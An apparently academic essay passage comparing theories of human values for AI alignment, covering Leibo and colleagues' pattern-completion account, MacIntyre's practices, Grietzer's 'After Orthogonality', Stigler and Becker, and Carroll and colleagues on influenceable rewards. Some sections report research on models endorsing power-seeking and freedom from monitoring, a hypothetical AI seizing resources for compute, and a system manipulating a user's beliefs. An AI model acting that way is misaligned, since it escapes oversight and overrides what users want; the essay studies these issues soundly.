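Someone who maximises expected value can also be following a sequence of questions: what her options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn this procedure as they learn other norms, and use it where their community demands it. Reviewers reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. A manager doesn't need a built-in drive to maximise anything, because if her workspace contains the goal of maximising quarterly profits, a network that has learned from enough business writing will continue with profitable strategies.

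People plausibly learn to list options and calculate expected values. But a person can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms without calculating anything, so showing that this procedure is a norm doesn't show that consistent choice is one. Some responses to incentives also can't depend on culture, since a rat will press a lever for food. Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives affect people, but they begin with adults who already have a culture and say less about how people acquire one.

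Leibo and colleagues' main example of skill without calculation is bow-making among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked, for example, how an arrow's speed would change if the bow took more strength to draw or the string sat further from the wood. The bow makers understood some of these effects but not others, and the older ones understood no more than the younger ones. Yet their bows kill a wide range of prey and provide most of the meat the Hadza eat. Leibo and colleagues add that most of the bow makers justified their designs with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

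Leibo and colleagues say this would be mysterious if the bow makers were rational agents with an accurate model of the world. But a rational agent doesn't need to know why a bow works. If a man wants a bow that kills game, and testing new designs would take weeks away from hunting, copying his elders may well have the highest expected utility. People likewise take antibiotics without knowing how they work. The interviews tested the bow makers' beliefs about mechanics, not their preferences, which are what a utility function represents.

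A better test would be to show a bow maker a design that clearly shoots further but isn't traditional, and let him use it where nobody can see. If he refused, that would suggest he cares about doing things the Hadza way for its own sake, though a utility function could represent that preference too. Harris told ASU News that the cultural and causal-understanding models shouldn't be seen as mutually exclusive, because some features of the bows and arrows were more likely to be accompanied by causal knowledge.

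### Is one mechanism simpler?

Leibo and colleagues defend their theory mainly by appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that it explains everything rational-choice theories explain, because a network can follow the utility-maximising procedure as one script among many. Rational-choice theories assume that people maximise utility and require the modeller to supply a utility function for every context. The new theory assumes only pattern completion, so they conclude that it is simpler and should be preferred.

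The argument depends on the two theories explaining the same data equally well. Leibo and colleagues defend this claim in general terms but do not fit both theories to a set of human choices. If p could be any network, it would fit every behaviour, as an unrestricted utility function does. The theory makes predictions only if someone fixes the network before looking at the behaviour, for example by training it on a culture's text.

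Such a network is complex. If a utility function for one situation takes 1,000 numbers and a fairly small language model has 8 billion, then by a crude count the model is the simpler description only if it replaces the utility functions for more than 8 million situations.

A defender could reply that rational-choice theorists need the same network. Anyone listing the options at Alice's table has to leave out eating the plate, and utility theory doesn't explain how they know to do that. This is a good reply, but it weakens the argument from simplicity. If both sides need the common sense in the network, we should compare what each adds to it. Rational-choice theorists add a utility function. Leibo and colleagues add a set of questions and initial memories, which the modeller also has to supply. In their example, they gave Alice her taste for apples by writing it into her memory.

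RLHF already combines the two approaches, since its reward models draw on what a language model absorbed from human text.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, show how much a modeller may have to add to a simple agent before it behaves as people do. (Logan Cross also co-authored the 2026 restatement of the theory.) They used agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to try to reproduce two published experiments on people. They began with a simple agent and added prompts only when it failed to behave as people had.

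In the first experiment, a bystander could pay $2 to take $6 from someone who had refused to share. Without individual personalities, every agent paid to punish. In the second, members of a group chose how much to put into a common fund. In some rounds they could also gossip about each other, and in others they could gossip and vote to exclude someone. Agents given personalities and prompted to consider what other players were like reproduced three of the human study's six main results. They reproduced two more only when they were also asked, "What's the best strategy for maximizing your long-term earnings in this game?"

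Leibo and colleagues could take this as support, since people have learned to maximise in settings such as games for money. But the researchers told the agents to maximise, after seeing where the simpler agents went wrong, instead of leaving them to infer this from the game. That is hard to distinguish from choosing a utility function to fit the data.

### What could tell the two accounts apart

This theory and a rational-choice model that includes norms make different predictions in some cases, but few studies compare them. Critics have so far published little about the theory.

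In a model like Bicchieri's, norms change what people want in a given setting, but people still maximise expected utility there. If maximising is itself a norm, people should satisfy the axioms of expected utility more often where others expect them to calculate. For example, fewer people should show Allais's pattern of choices in a finance exam than at a school raffle, even if the tickets and prizes are the same. The nearest evidence that Leibo and colleagues offer is about logic. People often fail abstract puzzles that require them to infer "it didn't rain" from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is dry", but they readily make this kind of inference in arguments. This shows that reasoning varies with the setting, but not that social sanctions cause the variation.

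Leibo and colleagues also hold that absorbed norms usually override explicit rules and change only slowly, through repetition. Sweden's switch to driving on the right is a difficult case for this view. Swedish drivers remembered only keeping left at home, and most presumably did so without thinking, yet they changed sides overnight. A rational-choice model predicts this if drivers dislike collisions and expect everyone else to switch. Leibo and colleagues could answer that the publicity and the oncoming cars changed the context, but they would then have to explain when a change of context outweighs a habit.

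They also cite brain recordings from people listening to a podcast, which suggest that the brain predicts the next word, as a language model does. This is evidence about how people understand speech, and choosing between an apple and a banana may work differently.

Simulations can test whether a network trained on text behaves like people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a repeated prisoner's dilemma that people had played in an earlier experiment, each with their neighbours in a network. The models differed widely in how much they cooperated. Leibo and colleagues criticise rational-choice models because small changes to the payoffs can transform the results, but the results of simulations with language models evidently also depend heavily on which model is used.

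The model that came closest, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the overall course of cooperation, which fell at first and then levelled off. It matched individual behaviour less well. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between them. For the simulated players the figures were 29.1% and 7 points. If a game lasted 50 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points among players who all cooperated at random with a probability of 29.1%, so the simulated players may hardly have differed in their tendency to cooperate. On an irregular network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the spread was nearly as wide as in people. The simulated players also responded differently from people to their neighbours' choices in the previous round. Making a fifth of the players act at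 random improved the fit in some respects but didn't correct this difference in responses.

These results are evidence against using a language model as a ready-made substitute for p. They are weaker evidence against the theory, because the agents had no life history, and Leibo and colleagues expect people who share a culture to differ mainly in their memories. Developers had also trained most of the models to be helpful assistants, which may have made the models more alike.

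Behaviour alone can't identify a norm, so Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, also measured expectations. They had 12 language-model agents play a game with a common fund for 20 rounds. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what players typically contributed and what contribution was socially acceptable, and included the answers in later prompts. This alone raised contributions with all four models tested, by 0.58 to 1.39 points out of 10. Leibo and colleagues would expect this of an actor whose choices depend on the questions she has just answered. But language models complete patterns by design, so the result doesn't show that people choose in the same way.

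### Predicting people and knowing what they would endorse

Even a perfect prediction of what people will do doesn't show what they would endorse. Leibo and colleagues point out that a network trained only on text from 1950 would learn that year's norms about gender and authority. It might predict very accurately who would speak at a meeting that year, but its accuracy would be no evidence that the women who kept quiet approved of those norms. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge in the original version of the theory that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour.

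Inverse reinforcement learning distinguishes what people want from their mistakes, although it has trouble telling them apart in practice. The pattern-completion theory has no underlying reward that an action could fail to maximise. On this theory, a woman who means to go to bed early but stays up every night is doing what a person like her does.

We could instead ask the network what she will wish she had done. If she complains of tiredness every morning, it will probably answer that she will wish she had gone to bed. A network trained on text can therefore predict both what people do and what they would endorse, and the two may differ. In the game with the common fund, the agents that Muralidharan and colleagues questioned agreed more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable. Someone still has to decide which prediction a machine should act on. That decision is a normative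 assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs, and the network doesn't supply it.

Leibo and colleagues would rather have AI systems behave appropriately than share anyone's goals, because they think societies hold together by having ways to resolve conflicts, even though their members' goals differ. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Researchers in 2016 thought it would be hard to write a reward function for this. A language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to someone, so its designers can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

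This works as long as janitors usually do what we want the robot to do. If the janitors in some building usually kept the phones they found, and nobody objected, a robot that copied them would keep the phones too. Its designers would have to tell it to behave like a good janitor, and it could not learn what a good janitor does from any number of precedents in that building.

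## Practices and the goods internal to them

A janitor's job has its own standards, so being a good janitor is different from doing what most janitors do. Many activities have such standards, which newcomers have to learn and can't set for themselves. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called these activities practices and based an account of ethics on them in *After Virtue* (1981). Some critics of utility functions have since borrowed the idea.

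MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people gain goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend their abilities and their ideas about what the activity is for. Chess and farming are practices, but planting turnips is not, although farmers do it. The University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point?* (2026), a blog post about cheating, stresses that people who take up a practice have to submit to its standards, often under the guidance of someone more experienced. A beginner who thinks that knights move in straight lines is wrong about chess, rather than having an unusual taste in it.

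### The child who plays for sweets

MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn it but badly wants sweets. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child now plays to win, but as long as sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if they can do so without getting caught.

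MacIntyre hopes that chess itself will eventually give the child other reasons to play, such as a particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. A child who plays for these gains nothing by cheating, since a win by cheating involves none of them.

Sweets are an external good of chess, because the child could get them in other ways. For adults, the external goods include money, status and prestige. MacIntyre calls the skill and the intensity internal goods for two reasons. We can specify them only in terms of chess or similar games, with examples from those games, and we can recognise them only through the experience of playing. He concludes that people without this experience are not competent to judge them.

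External goods are still real goods, and Breen (2016) points out in *Under Weber's Shadow* that MacIntyre accepts this. Breen adds that, for MacIntyre, farmers and fishermen aim at both internal and external goods, and no practice can last without external ones. A chess club, for example, has to pay its rent. But the two kinds of goods can conflict. MacIntyre holds that every practice requires truthfulness, justice and courage, and people can lose money or status by exercising these virtues.

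Suppose a learner watches two children play chess for 50 cents' worth of sweets per win while the adult is in the room. One wants only the sweets, and the other has come to like chess. Both try to win and neither cheats, so a reward function that values only sweets fits the behaviour of both. If the adult leaves and cheating raises the chance of winning from 40% to 90%, a child who cheats gains an extra 25 cents' worth of sweets on average. The child who wants only sweets will cheat, but the other won't if she values an honest game at more than 25 cents.

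A utility function can describe both children if its features distinguish winning from winning honestly. If the only features are sweets and wins, the learner may infer that the second child likes winning. A machine acting on this inference could tell her the best moves, which would deprive her of what she plays for.

### Goods that people can only have together

Chess needs an opponent and a shared set of rules, so its internal goods seem to belong to more than one person. The philosopher Charles Taylor considered such cases in his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods". *Irreducibly Social Goods as a Presupposition for the Defense of Collective Rights* explains that Taylor distinguishes irreducibly social goods from convergent goods, which we can break down into goods for individuals. A flood barrier is a convergent good because it protects a whole town, but its value is the sum of the benefits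 to each household. An irreducibly social good is one that a group shares, or one whose meaning depends on a common background, and we can't break it down in this way.

Friendship is an irreducibly social good because we can't describe it without mentioning two people who both understand that they are friends. A good can take two people to produce without being irreducibly social. Getting a sofa upstairs may take two people, for example, but we can describe the result without mentioning either of them.

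Rothfork's course notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, describe how Taylor extends this point to whole cultures. People find things satisfying in particular ways because of an understanding their culture has developed. Taylor thinks it is confused to value the culture only as a means to these satisfactions, because that assumes people could have got them some other way. He concludes that if the experiences are worth having, the culture is worth keeping for itself. A utilitarian could object that the only means to something is still just a means. Taylor would have to answer that a culture is part of these goods, as chess is part of playing chess well, and doesn't merely cause them.

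In *The Practice of Value*, Joseph Raz (2003) argued that some values exist only because people have, at some time, had practices that sustain them. He held that this social dependence thesis doesn't lead to cultural relativism. For example, excellence in opera couldn't exist before opera did, but it doesn't follow that an opera is excellent only in countries with opera houses.

Raz also distinguishes two kinds of relativism. Under local relativism, what is right in a place can depend on its practices, but only because of principles that hold everywhere. For example, people greet strangers by bowing in one country and by shaking hands in another, and each greeting is right where it is the custom because strangers deserve respect in both. Under radical relativism, every standard, including the standard that strangers deserve respect, is valid only where people practise it or where some other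 social condition holds.

### Three ways for a value to be social

When critics object that values are social, they may be making any of three claims:

- Values have social causes.
- Values are about social things.
- Some values don't exist, or we can't state them, apart from a shared activity.

The claim about causes is no threat to utility functions, which record what people prefer and not how they came to prefer it.

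The claim that values are about social things contradicts the individual claim, as the vain man and the flatmate Ann showed. But each of them still has a utility function over outcomes that include what other people do and think.

MacIntyre, Taylor and Raz each defend a version of the claim that some values depend on a shared activity for their existence or meaning. If they are right, a learner could study one person's choices for years and still not find out what she values.

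### Does a fitted function leave internal goods out?

Critics could use MacIntyre's account to argue as follows:

1. Some of the things people value are goods internal to practices.
2. The standards that define these goods belong to the practice, and no individual sets them.
3. Only people who take part in the practice can recognise these goods.
4. A function fitted to one person's choices draws only on those choices and on the features that its designers supplied.
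5. Such a function therefore leaves internal goods out.

People almost certainly value some internal goods, but they also value many things they can enjoy without taking part in any practice, such as warmth or relief from a headache. Raz accepts that some values are socially independent. The argument therefore applies more to a chess tutor or a research assistant than to a thermostat.

The premise about standards is also mostly right, though individuals can influence those standards. If a player keeps winning with an opening that everyone considered unsound, other players will change their minds about it. But she has to convince them, and her preference for the opening doesn't make it sound.

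This premise leaves open what a person in a practice wants. A mathematician may want her work to be good by the standards she holds now, or to be good mathematics, whatever that turns out to require. Suppose she admires a proof and then learns that it has a gap. She ranks the proof lower, but if she wanted good mathematics all along, what she wants hasn't changed. A learner that had assigned this proof a high utility would have recorded her mistake. To avoid this, it would need "is a good proof" as a feature, and her past choices don't define that feature.

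The weakest premise is that only participants can recognise internal goods. Chess programs evaluate moves better than any grandmaster, though they have never enjoyed a game. MacIntyre could reply that finding the strongest move is different from seeing why a game is beautiful or worth playing. Even so, people can want a good they can't recognise. A mother who has never played chess can want her daughter to have whatever good players get out of it, and can ask the chess teacher whether her daughter is getting it. A language model trained on what chess players have written can draw on the same kind of testimony.

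Defenders of utility functions can reply more generally that people value social things all the time. A banknote is worth something only because other people will accept it, and marriage exists only because of law and custom. Yet shoppers compare prices in pounds, and a woman can prefer marrying to staying single. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require outcomes to be possible without a society. A defender can therefore agree that the good of chess is social by nature and still assign it a number.

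This reply works against the claim that no utility function could include an internal good. However, the comparison with money is limited, because a shopper can spend £10 without understanding banking, but nobody can have the good of playing chess well without understanding chess. Someone who builds a machine to help people earn money may not need to know what they will spend it on, whereas someone who builds a chess tutor has to know what would spoil the game.

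The premise about fitted functions is true, but how far it supports the conclusion depends on what the designers give the learner. A learner can't tell from one woman's choice of concerts what makes a performance of a string quartet good. If its features are the ticket price, the distance and the start time, it will fit weights to those and learn nothing about the music. If its data include what musicians say about the performances, it may do much better. The conclusion holds for a learner that has only one person's choices and features that leave out the practice. This is evidence against the individual claim and a reason to collect data from practices as well as from individuals. One person's values could still have the form of a utility function.

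It also supports part of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. An assistant that must meet the standards of a role can learn those standards from people who know the role, without first working out how much an individual user cares about each standard.

### Practices in place of goals

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, published in the online magazine The Gradient in 2026, goes further than MacIntyre's account requires. Grietzer argues that rational people align their actions with practices and don't have goals, in the sense of final outcomes at which their actions aim. He describes a practice as a network of actions, dispositions, resources and criteria for judging actions that develops and promotes itself. He sums up how people act within a practice as "promote x x-ingly". An artist promotes art by making art, and someone who cares about honesty promotes honesty by honest means.

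His main example is research mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. Tao lists many qualities that good mathematics can have, including elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems. He notices that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to more work with the others. The very best work belongs to a larger story, and mathematicians sense, without being able to fully define it, that the work is "on to something". Tao adds that what counts as good depends on the state of the field, so mathematicians should keep debating it.

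Grietzer takes from this what he calls the material efficacy condition. The most excellent mathematics a mathematician can do must also be, roughly, the mathematics that does most to promote excellent mathematics in the future. He thinks a concept such as mathematical excellence can only refer to something if this condition holds in ordinary circumstances. It can fail in unusual ones, such as a billionaire promising $100 billion for research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would be poor mathematics, but it would greatly benefit the field.

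Grietzer also thinks that people in a practice reason about their values differently from people who sort everything into means and ends. Suppose freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable. Someone looking for a few basic ends may decide that only health and comfort matter, and that freedom is just a good means to them. Grietzer would instead count the connection in favour of valuing freedom for itself, because it suggests that freedom is part of something that flourishes as a whole. He points out that people who defend research in quantum physics often mention its applications, without meaning that only the applications matter.

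This seems a fair description of how people argue, but utility theory doesn't require anyone to reduce freedom to more basic ends. A utility function can give separate weight to freedom, health and comfort, and count the effect of each on the others. Grietzer himself presents this reduction as a common tendency, not a formal feature of the view he opposes.

### Could the mathematician be maximising something?

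Grietzer concedes that we may be able to split Tao's account into a utility function over mathematical achievements and a theory about which achievements lead to which, but he considers the split "artificial and misleading". In his notes he also accepts that we can rewrite any policy as a utility function, and that the choices he describes may maximise expected utility under an unnatural-looking one.

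An example shows how much these concessions matter. A mathematician can write up an elegant proof that leads to no further results, or a plainer one that she expects to lead to three more good results. She chooses the plainer one. She may be giving each good result a utility of 1 and maximising the total, which makes the options worth 1 and 4. Or she may be following the standards of mathematics and see that the plainer proof is more promising. By Grietzer's own condition, these explanations will usually predict the same choice as long as all her options are ways of doing mathematics, so a learner can't determine which is correct from her ordinary work.

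Now suppose she could also spread a false rumour about a rival, whose grant would then go to a better team that would produce ten good results. She will spread the rumour if she maximises the number of results, but not if she wants to promote mathematics mathematically. Grietzer cites *On Fraud*, by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, to support his view that scientists who simply maximised truth would turn to fraud and other underhand methods. Grietzer thinks scientists can work together because they try to influence science mainly by doing good science, which lets others judge their contributions.

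A defender can add a large penalty for false rumours, and the utility function will then fit the honest mathematician again. But the defender will also need penalties for bribes, threats, invented data and whatever else mathematicians would refuse to count as mathematics, and has to get that list from the practice of mathematics. Restricting the contexts in U(x, c) raised the same difficulty.

Grietzer's concessions therefore don't defeat his argument. Even if a utility function fits what mathematicians do, he needs to show only that it is a poor guide to what they would want a machine to do when the machine has options they never had. That is plausible, but he supports it only with arguments and examples. He suggests that practices are easier to learn and simpler to describe than the matching utility functions, but so far he has no measurements to support this.

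Grietzer also objects to ranking all possible outcomes. Suppose a planner values philosophy and considers Aristotle's work its greatest achievement. Should she fill the universe with separate civilisations that each reproduce ancient Greek philosophy? If not, is it because copies count for less, or because long histories count for more? Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher deciding what to write next doesn't have to answer them, because she only compares ways her own philosophical tradition might develop. The objection is to completeness over all outcomes, so she could still have a utility function over the choices she faces.

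### Promoting honesty honestly

Grietzer extends the formula to virtues such as kindness and honesty, which he treats as practices that apply to everything a person does. Here he writes down a decision rule. For honesty, an action a has the value

U(a) = f(honesty of a) + g(expected honesty of one's later actions, given a).

Both f and g are bounded, and g has the tighter bound. Suppose that f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3, and that an accountant has found an error in her firm's books.

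| Action | Honesty now (f) | Later honesty (g) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything, and be moved to a job with no reports to write | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Leave out a minor detail, and stay on as an auditor | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Lie, and be promoted to a post with decades of honest reports | 1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

She leaves out the detail. Someone who maximised lifetime honesty would lie if the promotion led to enough honest reports. Under Grietzer's rule, no number of honest reports would justify the lie, because g can never exceed 3 and the lie can never score more than 4.

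The alternative to goals is thus a sum of two utility functions. This is consistent with his position, since the kind of utility function he rejects values outcomes more or less independently of the actions that lead to them. Ordinary reward functions already allow some dependence on actions, because R(s, a) can give a lie a low reward whatever its consequences.

But they don't give special weight to the present action. On the day before the accountant reports, all the actions are still in the future, so they all count under g. She may then prefer to lie tomorrow, because decades of honest reports outweigh one lie. When tomorrow comes, the lie counts under f, and she refuses. Her ranking of the two courses has changed only because time has passed, which contradicts the context claim. A defender of the claim could add the moment of choice to the description of each outcome. Grietzer could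 reply that someone who plans today to lie tomorrow is already being less than honest, which would lower the plan's score under f.

### Responses to Grietzer

Most responses to the essay so far seem to be short reader comments. One complaint is that Grietzer doesn't explain what excellence would be for a machine, or why it should resemble human virtue. A related doubt is that calling an agent honest describes how it behaves without explaining what makes it behave that way. We know in outline how a system can use predictions to pursue a goal, by searching for the actions with the best results, but there is no equally general method for virtues.

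Grietzer himself raises the problem of where a practice ends. An AI mathematician that opens a programming tool is presumably still doing mathematics, but he asks whether the same is true of one that takes over the Earth's resources to get more computing power. He thinks mathematics may have natural boundaries that exclude such a takeover. For work outside those boundaries, such as raising money or building offices, he proposes support practices with their own standards. A good couples' therapist, for instance, helps a relationship without becoming part of it. He relies on kindness and honesty to stop a support practice from harming everyone else.

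The formula can't do this by itself, because it fits bad practices as well as good ones. A gang that recruits by violence promotes violence violently, and its success brings in more recruits. Grietzer acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, tested something close to his proposal. They trained language models on three constitutions. The first described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, who pursues excellence with honesty, justice and self-respect. The second described a subordinate agent, based on what Aristotle wrote about slaves. The third was a generic list of principles about being helpful and harmless.

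The virtuous models did especially well on ordinary safety, such as refusing to help with weapons or misinformation. But with more safety training, they more often endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a far more capable system, such as seeking power or freedom from monitoring. The subordinate models showed the least of this behaviour but were the easiest to misuse.

This is only indirect evidence about Grietzer's proposal. The virtuous constitution called for autonomy and self-worth, so it is not very surprising that the models showed a preference for less supervision. Grietzer proposes that an AI practise transparency and openness to correction as virtues, which Del Pinal and colleagues didn't test. Their results may also depend on whose virtues the constitution lists. Aristotle admired a man who knows his own worth, but a monk who considered humility the greater virtue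 would have written a different constitution.

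## Traditions and preferences that change

Aristotle's proud man and the humble monk learned their virtues in different traditions, and later members of each tradition argued over what they had inherited. MacIntyre thinks a tradition in good order consists partly of such arguments, and that a tradition that no longer has them is dying or already dead. His examples, in a passage of *After Virtue* that appears in Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*, are universities, farms and hospitals. The people who work in a hospital carry on a tradition of medicine and keep arguing about what good medicine is.

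This is his main answer to the charge of conservatism. On his account, "we have always done it this way" can start an argument but can't settle it. Critics have also accused him of nostalgia for Athens and the Middle Ages. He denies this in a passage quoted in Hyperlogos' *MacIntyre*, and claims only that we need to learn from some aspects of the past to understand ourselves.

### How one tradition can lose to another

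The charge of relativism is harder to answer. MacIntyre, as quoted by Mars Hill Audio, holds that the standards for justifying a belief "themselves emerge from and are part of" a tradition. If so, nobody can compare two traditions from a neutral position, and it seems that each will always be superior by its own standards.

MacIntyre replies that a tradition can also fail by its own standards. He calls such a failure an epistemological crisis, an idea that Trenery (2014) treats as central to his account of how one tradition can be superior to another. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre describes people who keep failing to solve problems that, by their tradition's standards, they should be able to solve. To recover, they need new ideas that solve the problems, explain why the old ideas couldn't, and preserve enough of the old beliefs for the tradition to continue.

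Sometimes people can't find ideas that solve their tradition's problems, but they learn a rival tradition well enough to think in its terms. They may then find that the rival solves those problems and explains why their own tradition was bound to get stuck. This gives them reasons they already accept for thinking the rival is better. One of MacIntyre's examples is Galileo, whose physics let people see why late medieval physics kept running into trouble. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) applies the idea to religions. A religion that overcomes a crisis has justified its claims in that case. But a religion can also fail to overcome one, so converting to another can be rational.

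But MacIntyre's method provides no way to choose between two traditions when neither is in crisis. He could say that at most one of them is right where they disagree, but that wouldn't help people who have to choose between them today.

A tradition changes what its members want, which is important for anyone who wants to learn people's values. In *On Having Survived the Academic Moral Philosophy of the 20th Century*, published in Church Life Journal, MacIntyre says that we learn to distinguish what we desire from what is worth choosing by taking part in practices such as farmwork or playing in a string quartet, because the standards of these practices discipline and transform our desires.

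Suppose Clara takes up the violin and wants to play fast, showy pieces. Five years later she wants to play slow movements in tune, and she says speed used to hide her bad intonation. A model trained on her first-year preferences would capture only one stage in their development. She later criticised those preferences by the standards of violin playing, which her first-year choices barely reflected. Those standards may change too, so recording her preferences in the fifth year wouldn't solve the problem either.

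Later preferences aren't always better, since people also become jaded or pick up bad habits. MacIntyre's account of crises, which he proposed for traditions and not for individual lives, suggests asking whether Clara can explain, in terms of something she already cared about, why the change was an improvement. She can, because she always wanted to sound good.

### The same musician with fixed tastes

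Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar among people. They explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes rather than changes in taste, and they include implicit prices that are not set in a market.

In their theory, people don't get utility directly from what they buy. They use goods, time and skill to produce the things they value. One of these is music appreciation, M, and utility is U(M, Z), where Z stands for everything else. The appreciation that Clara produces in year j is

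Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ), with Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ).

Here tⱼ is the time she spends on music, and Sⱼ is her "music capital", the skill she has built up through past listening and playing. Eⱼ is the effect of her education. As Sⱼ grows, she gets more appreciation from each hour, but U never changes.

Suppose appreciation is simply skill multiplied by hours. Clara starts with a skill of 1 and spends two hours a week on music, so a unit of appreciation costs her an hour. When her skill reaches 4, a unit costs her 15 minutes. What she does next depends on the elasticity of her demand, which is the percentage by which the amount she wants rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is 1.5, she wants 4^1.5 = 8 times as much appreciation and spends four hours a week on music. If it is 0.5, she wants only twice as much, and one hour is enough. (This ignores a further reason to start early, which is that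 each hour also builds skill for later.)

Stigler and Becker explain heroin with the same model in reverse. Using heroin reduces the user's capacity to get euphoria from it. If that capacity falls to a quarter and the price elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5, the user takes twice as much heroin and gets half as much euphoria, without any change in taste.

They treat custom as capital too. Gathering information and making decisions takes time and effort, so following a habit is often easier than working out the best action each time. After a permanent change, such as rapid economic development, older people keep to their customs more than young people do because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, extends the approach to virtue, which he models as a tool rather than a taste. MacIntyre would object that a child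 who plays chess honestly only because it benefits her has a reason to cheat when it no longer does.

Both accounts predict that Clara will play more chamber music as she improves. On Stigler and Becker's account, she always valued appreciation as much as she does now, but used to get little of it from an hour of playing. On MacIntyre's, she now wants things she couldn't have wanted before, and thinks some of her earlier preferences were mistaken.

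We can't tell from her hours which account is right. Suppose t hours of music are worth a√(S·t) to her, where S is her skill and a is the strength of her taste. This equals (a√S)·√t, so quadrupling her skill has the same effect on her choices as doubling her taste. The economist Gene Callahan, writing for the Mises Institute, complains that Stigler and Becker have defined changes in taste out of existence. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by whether it yields more useful predictions than the alternative.

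Separating the accounts would require a measure of Clara's skill that doesn't depend on how much music she chooses, such as a test of her ear. If her skill, income and free time stay the same and she still loses interest in the violin, fixed tastes become harder to defend. Age could provide evidence for fixed tastes. Stigler and Becker's theory, unlike MacIntyre's account, implies that a beginner of 70 has less reason to practise than an equally able beginner of 20, because she has less time to enjoy the results.

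If a musician now winces at a tune she used to love, her standards have probably changed, because extra skill alone gives her no reason to dislike it. *Demand* (2011), a chapter on the economics of culture, cites an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. This fits the idea that skill adds pleasures without removing any. But the survey compared different people, and those with broad tastes may be more likely to take up music. A musician can also keep listening to songs she now thinks less of, so her listening habits may not show that her standards have changed.

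Stigler and Becker can account for much of the contrary evidence by attributing it to new information, as they do with advertising. In their model, an advertisement raises the appreciation or prestige that people believe they get from a product, "whether real or fancied", without changing their tastes. If a teacher's argument about Brahms also counts as information, hardly anything could show that Clara's tastes had changed. The theory is then open to the same objection as an unrestricted U(x, c), that it fits any behaviour.

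If Clara's tastes are fixed, a machine that offers her lessons is helping her get more of what she already wants, but if they aren't, it is also influencing what she will want.

### Machines that change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such influence. Their model has states S, actions A, and a set Θ of cognitive states that the person may be in. A cognitive state θ includes everything in her that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition function

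T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

gives the chance of each next state of the world and of the person, so the machine's action a can change both. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and two of them can score the same event differently.

In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at −100, while the conspiracy theorist scores them at −100 and 100. Each version of Bob also judges what the system should do while he is in the other state, and the two disagree completely.

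Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgement counts. The table applies them to three steps that start with the original Bob.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Always show | Never show | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 | Show |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 | Show |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 | Don't show |
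| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | 30 | Don't show |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, with no influence on him allowed | Ruled out | 30 | Don't show |
| Myopic | Bob now, about the next step only | −100 | 10 | Don't show |
| Privileged | Whichever Bob the designer picks | −300 or 300 | 30 or −300 | Depends on the pick |
| Unambiguous | Every Bob, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Ruled out | Allowed | Don't show |

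Under the real-time notion, the first step is a loss of 100 and each later step is a gain of 100, so converting Bob produces a net gain if there are at least three steps. Under the final notion, converting him produces a net gain even if there is only one step.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example, with the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, that weakens the case for the cautious notions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, or at least hesitate over whether to. But a rule that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases the same way.

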